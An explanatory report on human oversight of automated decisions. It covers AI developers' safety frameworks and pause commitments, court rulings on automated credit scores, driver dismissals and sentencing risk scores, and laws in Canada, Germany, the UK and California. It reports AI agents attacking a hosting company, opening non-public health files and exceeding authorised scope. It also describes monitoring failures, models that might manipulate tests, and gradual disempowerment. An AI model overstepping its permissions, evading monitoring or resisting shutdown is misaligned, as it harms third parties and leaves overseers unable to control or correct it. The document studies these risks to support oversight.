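Blame can shift from the person who makes the final decision to the algorithm, as well as the other way. After the exam results, Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although people had chosen the algorithm and approved its use. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found signs of the same shift in bail decisions. When an algorithm recommended leniency, judges' lenient decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had made it too.

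### Studying only failures

Inquiries can't show how often human control fails, because they begin with a disaster or a scandal. No government appoints a commission when an officer catches a wrong refusal before the letter goes out. Five failures could occur whether reviewers catch nearly every error or almost none. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

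The selection probably also affects evidence about blame. If a company, a court and the newspapers all quickly accept that an operator made a mistake, there is less pressure to investigate the system she was operating. The cases that best fit Elish's description may therefore be the least likely to produce a long public report.

Aviation reduces this problem by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and others can report incidents that caused no accident. A benefits agency could log each wrong output that staff stopped and what alerted them to it. The log would still miss errors nobody noticed, so the agency would also need to test staff with planted errors.

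## What AI developers' safety frameworks assume about stopping a system

One decision by a company that develops AI agents can stop every copy of a model that runs on the company's own servers. Developers' safety frameworks, which cover severe risks from their models, rely on someone making that decision in time.

### Approving an action and stopping a model

A user has the final say over a single action if the agent must ask before it deletes a folder or pays an invoice. The developer has the final say over whether to train, release, pause work on or withdraw the model itself.

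The power to block an agent's action is separate from the power to withdraw the model. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder can't make the developer withdraw the model, and the executives who approved the model's release aren't told about the folder. Even the developer can't fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

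### Who decides at four companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

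Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) also keep the decision inside each company.

| Company | Who decides | When the company would stop |
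|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | It promises to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | It won't release a model with "High" capabilities without sufficient safeguards, and requires them during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | It may put deployment or development on hold if its safeguards are inadequate |
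| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | It will pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce |

Microsoft's promise has the firmest wording, but Microsoft also judges what counts as "sufficiently".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, though the company rewrote it in 2026, after the study. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only what companies had written, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

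Vague wording also makes a promise hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promised only to consider a pause could comply by discussing one, without ever pausing.

All four frameworks assume that the company will notice a serious problem and act on it, even at a commercial cost. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that rules on AI generally assume companies can recognise and act on risks, and that this assumption is largely untested. They checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes unlisted companies such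 as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company can manage a risk without disclosing it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

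Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two scenarios, both involving a model it calls "highly capable". This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or one that coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

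- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

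Suppose Anthropic needs six months to finish its safeguards and a careless rival is three months behind. The second promise doesn't apply because the rival is careless. The first may never apply, and if it does, it lapses when the rival catches up, with the safeguards half finished. Anthropic could still choose to wait. It revised the policy in April to make clear that it might pause in other circumstances, and the policy now states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. But its executives would have to decide that at the time.

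Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and argues that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions.

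The two sides differ partly over what happens when one company stops alone. If its rivals carry on, the careful company loses influence during a long pause and may make nobody safer. A binding promise is much more valuable if a pause would prompt other companies or governments to act. Unlike good judgment, such a promise constrains executives when stopping is most expensive and their judgment is under the most pressure, but only until the company rewrites it, as Anthropic did.

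### Noticing in time

A company with the authority to stop its AI agents can't use it on conduct it doesn't know about. OpenAI had that authority throughout two incidents in 2026 but learned of its agents' involvement only later. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

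An agent can keep acting until people notice the problem, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. OpenAI has since worked on the last step. On 18 November it published safeguards that include stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because nine days is so much longer than 35 seconds, a fast stop would have made little difference in July unless OpenAI had also noticed sooner.

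The same safeguards also cover detecting problems. OpenAI will train models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. As with the car that brakes for a child, people decide beforehand what should trigger a stop, but nobody approves it when it happens.

Monitoring can miss problems, and may miss more when the model is capable. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also says AI might one day do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, which could make the evidence suspect. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. Its executives could then have formal authority over a model but depend on other models' output to decide whether to use that authority.

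In August, OpenAI responded to evidence of risk by announcing a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and reports that OpenAI had found an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" that threshold. If OpenAI's account is right, the company paused before it was certain, as a precaution requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this training and began rewriting its safety framework.

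In September OpenAI paused training again and shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case is the better evidence that the arrangement can work, because the company used its final say before the public could use the model.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop for safety even when it has competitors. They don't show how a company would respond to a problem that took a year to fix, or how many problems went unnoticed.

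The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The incidents were serious, but they didn't meet this definition because OpenAI regained control of its agents. The definition is hard to apply in practice, because people may not find out whether they can still stop a system until they try.

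### Instructions to accept correction

A company can carry out a decision to stop a model more easily if the model doesn't resist. In their published documents on how they want their models to behave, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask the models to accept human correction.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to disagree, object and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. It forbids Claude to lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to prevent people from correcting, retraining or shutting it down. If there is a disagreement about safety among the people and organisations Claude answers to, Anthropic's official decision processes "get the final say". Anthropic's reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has any special wisdom.

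The main argument for accepting correction in Anthropic's constitution is that training is imprecise. A model could end up with harmful values without anyone knowing, including the model, so people need to be able to find and fix the mistake. Accepting correction could prevent a disaster if Claude's values are bad, and if they are good, something is lost only when Claude is right and the people overseeing it are wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this loss may not be small, and accepts it anyway.

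Under the constitution, Claude should accept a shutdown even if it is confident that the shutdown is a mistake. This is a stronger requirement than in the off-switch game, where the robot defers only while it is uncertain enough about what the person wants.

Anthropic teaches models to accept correction through the same imprecise training that teaches them values. That training could produce a model with the wrong values, or one that accepts correction only when it expects someone to be watching. Anthropic aims for both good values and acceptance of oversight, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. This helps if the two fail separately, but a single flaw in training could damage both.

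OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the spec, models should work out what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI says this is because models need to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight.

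Mowshowitz finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of whose instructions take priority is essentially unchanged. But OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects to a level where a user can override it. Following intent also gives the model more to decide. An agent told to "clear the calendar" has little to interpret if it follows the instruction literally, but if it tries to do what the user really wants, it must judge which meetings she would want to keep. OpenAI's remedy is for the model to check with the user when it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection.

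OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. Both documents are therefore most like the promise about design described earlier, and only a model's behaviour can show whether the company has kept that promise.

### What people ask for and what they approve

People who use agents at work say they want to keep the final decision over important actions. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95% of survey participants wanted a person always to confirm before an agent makes a critical business decision, and 86% supported requiring that a person keep ultimate authority and be able to intervene, override or disengage the agent.

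The sample was only 22 workshop participants, including developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists, according to the companion paper, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026). The percentages therefore represent about 21 and 19 people. All three researchers work at SAP, which sells business software.

In twelve follow-up interviews, people said critical decisions included spending above a set limit, choosing a long-term supplier and doing anything that affects employees. They didn't want to approve every step.

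The same researchers also showed 107 users pairs of screens from an imaginary agent that helps a logistics worker load trucks, and asked which they preferred. Detailed information about the agent's reasoning, sources and next steps raised the chance that someone would choose a screen by 38 percentage points. A warning on low-confidence recommendations raised it by 22 points. A button to stop or pause the agent raised it by only 5 points, and that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0502).

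People may still care about control. They may value seeing what the agent is doing because they need to know when to step in. The experiment also didn't test the requirement that 95% had supported, since the screens didn't differ in whether the agent asked for confirmation.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. In a separate study published in February, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in ("on the loop").

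People can approve 93% of an agent's requests and still want to confirm critical decisions, since most requests are probably routine. Like an override rate, the approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests people catch. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed every action still let many unrequested actions through.

Anthropic responded by having a second model screen actions, so that the agent needs to ask less often. In Anthropic's own tests, the screening missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. A user who relies on the screening sees only the actions it selects for her attention, so she can confirm every critical decision only if the model correctly identifies them all.

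### Losing influence while keeping the decision

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any system resisting shutdown and without anyone formally handing over power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
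2. AI systems could come to do more of this work better or more cheaply than people.
3. Competition would push companies and states to replace people, even if many of those in charge had doubts.
4. Institutions that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them.
5. A loss of influence in one area would weaken people in others, as when companies use their wealth to shape politics.

If AI companies provided most of a government's tax revenue and AI systems wrote its budget forecasts, options and drafts, voters' wishes could have less effect on the budget, even if the government still held elections and a minister still signed every budget. People would formally keep the final decision but lose much of what made it valuable.

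The definition of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026 fits this case poorly, because someone is still nominally in charge of each system. The report's 2025 edition described a closer match, "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust AI decisions or can't follow them.

One reply is that people can hand over tasks without losing power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic way to restore it. They argue that delegation alone doesn't establish this, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those safeguards depend on the same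 influence that people would be losing. A parliament can pass a law to restrict AI, but enforcing it is harder if the state can't pay its bills without AI companies.

AI systems might also help. If each person had a system that faithfully served her interests, it could warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. This reply is strongest if such systems are cheap and widely available, and weaker if the most capable ones serve companies and states whose interests differ from hers. Such systems also wouldn't remove the competition that puts those who hold back at a disadvantage.

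The first step of the argument is also open to question. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies although most no longer work, so economic usefulness can't be the only reason governments listen to people. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and no country has yet tested what happens when that dependence ends.

An organisation's ability to stop an AI system depends largely on whether people could still take back the work. It can test this on a small scale by running a process without its AI agents for a week and recording which decisions its staff can no longer make.

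## How courts decide whether a person or a machine decided

When a legal right depends on whether a person or software made a decision, a court must settle the question, though a company can operate for years without doing so. Judges in Europe, Australia and the United States have used different tests, which can give different answers on the same facts.

### A credit score as a decision

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) had to decide whether producing a credit score was already a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of each factor secret and said its business partners made the actual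 decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so she sued the authority in Wiesbaden, and the court there referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the credit score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and software alone had produced the score. The score also significantly affected the woman because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

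The CJEU treated the credit agency's score as the decision, so it did not have to examine what the lender's staff had done. The score is still automated even if a loan officer handles the application afterwards.

The CJEU's main reason was that people would otherwise lose their protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the woman an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

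Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, finds it less clear that a score can be a decision. One difficulty is that the same score is a decision if one bank follows it and only information if another gives it little weight, and SCHUFA may not know in advance which will happen. But an agency that sells scores to lenders should expect them to use the scores to refuse loans.

### Proving that the score mattered

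The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings about how banks behaved and did not presume that every lender follows the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts then disagreed about what a claimant must prove. The regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk that the score had a decisive influence was enough. The Bayreuth court presumed such influence unless SCHUFA could disprove it, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined an individual decision, pointing out that lending rules also require banks to consider things like income.

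That proof can be hard to get. In LG München II's *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), a regional court ruling, a man blamed his score for several setbacks:

- He had failed to rent a flat, but couldn't remember whether the landlord had seen his score.
- A bank had demanded a larger deposit for a car, but because of a particular negative entry in his file, not the score.
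- A lender had refused to finance a virtual reality headset. Its letter even described the refusal as a decision under Article 22, but nothing showed that the lender had received a SCHUFA score.

He lost. The court may have been right about all three, but the evidence on the headset was in the lender's files, not his.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to show that a score was decisive. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores, and a Dresden court had largely ruled in their favour. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the federal court overturned those rulings because nobody had established that the scores had harmed the claimants. But according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, it also held that courts should presume a score was decisive if the claimant shows that SCHUFA sent it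 to a company and a refusal followed soon afterwards.

This rule determines who bears the risk of missing evidence. A refusal soon after a score doesn't show that the score caused it, since the applicant might have had no income. The man with the headset would still have to show that SCHUFA had sent the lender a score. Reuters adds that a German law taking effect on 20 November 2026 will require SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not anyone has been refused, so many future claimants may not need the presumption.

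Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) also applies the SCHUFA test, under which profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides what a third party does. The company that brought the appeal complained about having to explain a score that might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". Austrian judges had already applied the test to a public employment service whose software estimated job seekers' chances while counsellors formally made the decisions. The SCHUFA reasoning can therefore apply to an office that uses its own software, with no outside agency involved.

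A claimant who succeeds gets an explanation, but not necessarily the loan. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the credit agency had used and how, though not necessarily to see the algorithm. In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied this to the original SCHUFA case, in which a woman had complained to the Hesse authority in October 2018. Her score had been 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, reports that the court found SCHUFA's general description inadequate and told the authority to act.

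### Token review at Uber

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could point to a reviewer of its own when drivers challenged the closure of their accounts. Uber had told the drivers that they had committed fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact. Four drivers demanded the information that the GDPR guarantees to people subject to solely automated decisions.

The Amsterdam District Court rejected that part of their claim in March 2021. Uber had explained that a risk team in Kraków reviewed suspected fraud and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss this ruling alongside one from the same month against Ola, a similar company. In the Ola case, a Dutch court recognised for the first time a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision.

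In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling for three of the four drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected the company's "human in the loop" defence and found the reviews only symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The court also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold the explanation. In companion rulings that day, it classed several other processes as automated decisions, including Ola's fraud probability scores.

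The two courts considered the same review process, but the District Court accepted Uber's description of it, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the people involved had made a difference. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the evidence was insufficient to show that Uber had wrongly refused a fourth driver's request. The Court of Appeal therefore found only that Uber had failed to prove the value of some of its reviews.

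The appeal ruling resembles the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidance against token human review. Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A company can't escape the rule on such decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The UK put a related test into statute in 2025.

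This standard covers power, information and skill, but it doesn't mention time. A qualified reviewer with full access to the file and ten seconds to read it could formally meet the first two requirements, but she could hardly consider all the relevant data.

### A letter without a decision

European courts have mostly asked whether a human contributed enough to a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia instead had to determine whether a letter expressed any decision.

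Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and that this included the interest. An official had entered details into a computer template, and the software produced and sent the letter without him reading it. After Pintarich paid, the tax office told him he still owed a large amount of interest.

The judges held, by two to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority said a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The official had never reached the conclusion that the letter expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation and that an authority shouldn't be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision. The High Court of Australia declined to hear an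 appeal.

The majority's test protects the public from clerical accidents that would bind the state. But it leaves citizens to bear the consequences of those accidents, even though they can't see into an official's mind and the office chose the template. If an agency fully automated a procedure, a court might find no mental process behind the outcome, and a refused applicant might have no "decision" to challenge.

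*Pintarich* doesn't go quite that far, because a person was involved and he had intended something other than what the letter said. Parliament can also avoid the problem by statute, as Australian social security law does by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. Without such a provision, Kerr's warning still applies.

### Risk scores and the judge's discretion

American courts have accepted risk scores on the basis that a judge remains free to depart from them.

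In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property. The trial judge had mentioned his high score on a questionnaire that estimates the risk of reoffending. Malenchik argued that such scores were unreliable and that using them usurped the judge's role. The court held that judges could use the scores as one source of information, for example when designing a probation programme or deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence. They could not treat a score as an aggravating factor or use it to set the length of the sentence.

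The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew on that ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited this when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose method was a trade secret, and that a sentence should depend on the individual, not on statistics about a group.

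Loomis lost because the score had not been decisive. The judge had given other reasons and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required written warnings about the tool's limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. That year, a Kansas appeals court was stricter about access and held that a defendant was entitled to see his full risk assessment.

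The judge may have been sincere when he said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but he had already seen the score and couldn't test his claim. No appeal court can withhold the score and rerun the case, as the Dane County trial in effect did across many defendants. Written warnings don't show that a judge decided independently of the score, since people in experiments often follow bad advice after a warning.

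### Four tests for one refusal

These tests lead to very different results in the case of the plumber whose credit score was wrong. Suppose the loan officer clicked "confirm" without opening his file, although she could have lent to him by writing down a reason.

| Test | Question | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal signature | Who issued the refusal? | The officer, for the bank |
| Actual influence (SCHUFA) | Did the bank draw strongly on the score? | The agency's software |
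| Mental process (*Pintarich*) | Did a person reach the conclusion that the letter expresses? | The officer, or nobody |
| Power to depart (*Malenchik*, *Loomis*) | Could she have decided otherwise? | The officer |

The signature test is the easiest to apply, and SCHUFA essentially relied on it in its defence. It also gives a company the most control over the result, since a bank can put an employee's name on every letter.

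Under the influence test, the bank's 99.6% refusal rate for applicants who scored below 60 looks very much like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. The plumber could demand an explanation from the agency and learn how much his namesake's debts had lowered his score. He could get a copy of his data either way, because that right doesn't depend on Article 22. PayTechLaw advises banks that want to avoid a finding of decisive influence to document a full assessment, including any human involvement. A bank could use such records to rebut a presumption, but a court should check that someone actually did the work they describe.

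The mental-process test is the hardest to apply. If the officer thought "below 60, so refuse", she reached a conclusion, though with little thought. If she was clearing her queue without noticing what each letter said, arguably nobody decided. That would help a taxpayer's creditor or an agency that wanted to withdraw a mistaken approval, but it wouldn't help the plumber. An Australian court would also have little reason to use the test in his case, because his bank isn't exercising a statutory power.

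She is formally allowed to depart from the score, and officers did so four times last year. American courts have accepted that kind of discretion, at least for judges who also give reasons other than the score. Under the token-gesture standard, however, the decision would probably count as the machine's, because she had the authority to change the result but never looked at the relevant data.

Some of these answers are compatible, because the courts were protecting different things. The CJEU wanted borrowers to be able to get an explanation, the Australian majority asked what bound the tax office, and the American courts asked whether a sentence was fair. But a law that refers only to "a human decision" leaves the choice of test to whichever court hears the first dispute. The influence test comes closest to the complaint of someone refused because of a bad score, and the German presumption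 makes that test usable.

### The disputes that reach a judge

Court rulings can't show how often machines make decisions. A case reaches court only if someone knows or suspects that software was involved, suffers enough harm to care, and has the money and patience to sue. A bank that corrects its mistakes when customers complain may never appear in a law report.

The result also depends on who has the burden of proof and whether the defendant appears. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 the Amsterdam court found it could treat the drivers' dismissals as solely automated, and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week. Uber had not appeared to defend the claim, so the judges heard no evidence about its reviewers. A month earlier, when Uber did present its case, the same court had accepted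 that people were involved.

The American cases are selective in another way, because defendants appeal when a high score may have counted against them, not when a low score kept them out of prison. *Malenchik* and *Loomis* therefore don't show how often judges released people because a machine had rated them low-risk.

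## Whether stating the assumption changes the rules

A legislature can settle some of these disputes in advance by writing down what it expects a person to do. Some governments do this more openly than others. Canada states that certain decisions must be made by a person, while German law specifies when a decision doesn't need one.

### Canada: a person for high-impact decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers about 97 federal institutions. Before an institution uses software to help decide something that affects people's rights or interests, it must assess the likely impact and publish the result. The assessment gives the software one of four levels, from level I, where the effects tend to be brief and reversible, to level IV, where they tend to be irreversible and perpetual. The 2023 version of the directive lets software decide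 alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, it requires people to intervene at specific points and adds that "the final decision must be made by a human".

The directive thus links two senses of "final". If an outcome is hard to undo, a person must make the binding decision.

The directive's scope may matter more than that sentence. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying to a decision when a person takes a real part in it, but the Canadian duties remain. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and that showing the officer a score or a summary is enough to trigger it. A department that adds a reviewer must still test the software for bias, tell claimants it is being used and explain refusals, so it has little reason to add a nominal reviewer just to avoid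 the rules.

Canada also avoids the circular reasoning in which having a reviewer lowers a system's risk score and the low score then makes the reviewer seem unnecessary. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department's safeguards don't change the system's impact level.

One gap is that the directive leaves out software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The cleaner lost her housing support because software divided her yearly income by twelve, and a department might call that a calculation. The averaging is better seen as somebody's choice than as the legal rule, because the law referred to monthly earnings. But the department would apply the directive only if it noticed that choice.

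The 2023 sentence also doesn't specify what the human must do before deciding. An officer who clicks "confirm" on a queue of refusals has arguably complied. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (draft, November 2024) kept the sentence and proposed three additions for high-impact systems. People would review outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness", they could override them, and staff would receive recurring training. Departments would also record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to correct problems.

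The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as improving testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

The draft's combination of records is more useful than an override rate alone. A complaint can reveal an error that both the software and the officer missed, though only if the claimant complains. The draft also doesn't set a minimum time for the officer to read a file.

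### Germany: a person where the law leaves a choice

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke a hygiene rule. It has a margin of judgment when it has some freedom in applying an open-ended term, such as "suitable" for a civil service post.

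German law makes the assumption visible in a different way. A person must make the decision unless the law fixes the result and legislators have said that this kind of decision does not need a person.

Whether the law gives an authority discretion has little to do with how likely a mistake is. The cleaner's income limit was fixed, so nobody had discretion, but the software still got her income wrong. German law partly addresses this by requiring an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would have missed. If the cleaner had written that her hours were irregular, the authority would have had to consider this.

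A parallel provision for social benefits, section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This protection depends on recognising unusual cases, and software that averages income may not flag the ones it gets wrong.

Canada and Germany can therefore reach opposite results. Suppose software must interpret messy pay records, but the law leaves no discretion about the outcome. Canada could require a human to make the decision to refuse, because losing a home is hard to reverse, while Germany might not. A small discretionary waiver of a late fee could be fully automated in Canada, but not under Germany's section 35a.

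### The UK: a clearer test and a weaker restriction

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

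Parliament thereby put the British regulator's existing view of rubber-stamping into statute. But it didn't specify the time, information or authority a reviewer needs, so people could still dispute whether a review is "meaningful" when an officer has ten seconds per file.

The same Act made automation easier, which shows that a law can be more explicit about human involvement while requiring less of it. An organisation may now generally take significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about them and lets them give their view, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

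That may make organisations more honest. If the plumber's bank could openly automate refusals but had to give him an explanation and a human review, it would have less to gain from pretending that an officer had considered his file. It might still pretend, because those duties would not apply if an officer had meaningfully reviewed the decision.

### California: "solely" and "primarily"

California's legislature approved the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, at the end of its 2026 session. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (2026), in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, says the bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. His office says it would be the first such law in the United States if enacted.

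The bill also covers decisions in which a person takes part. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers who rely "primarily" on a system must arrange human review, notify the worker and give access to data. A news article on the senator's website, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), adds that the reviewer must corroborate the decision.

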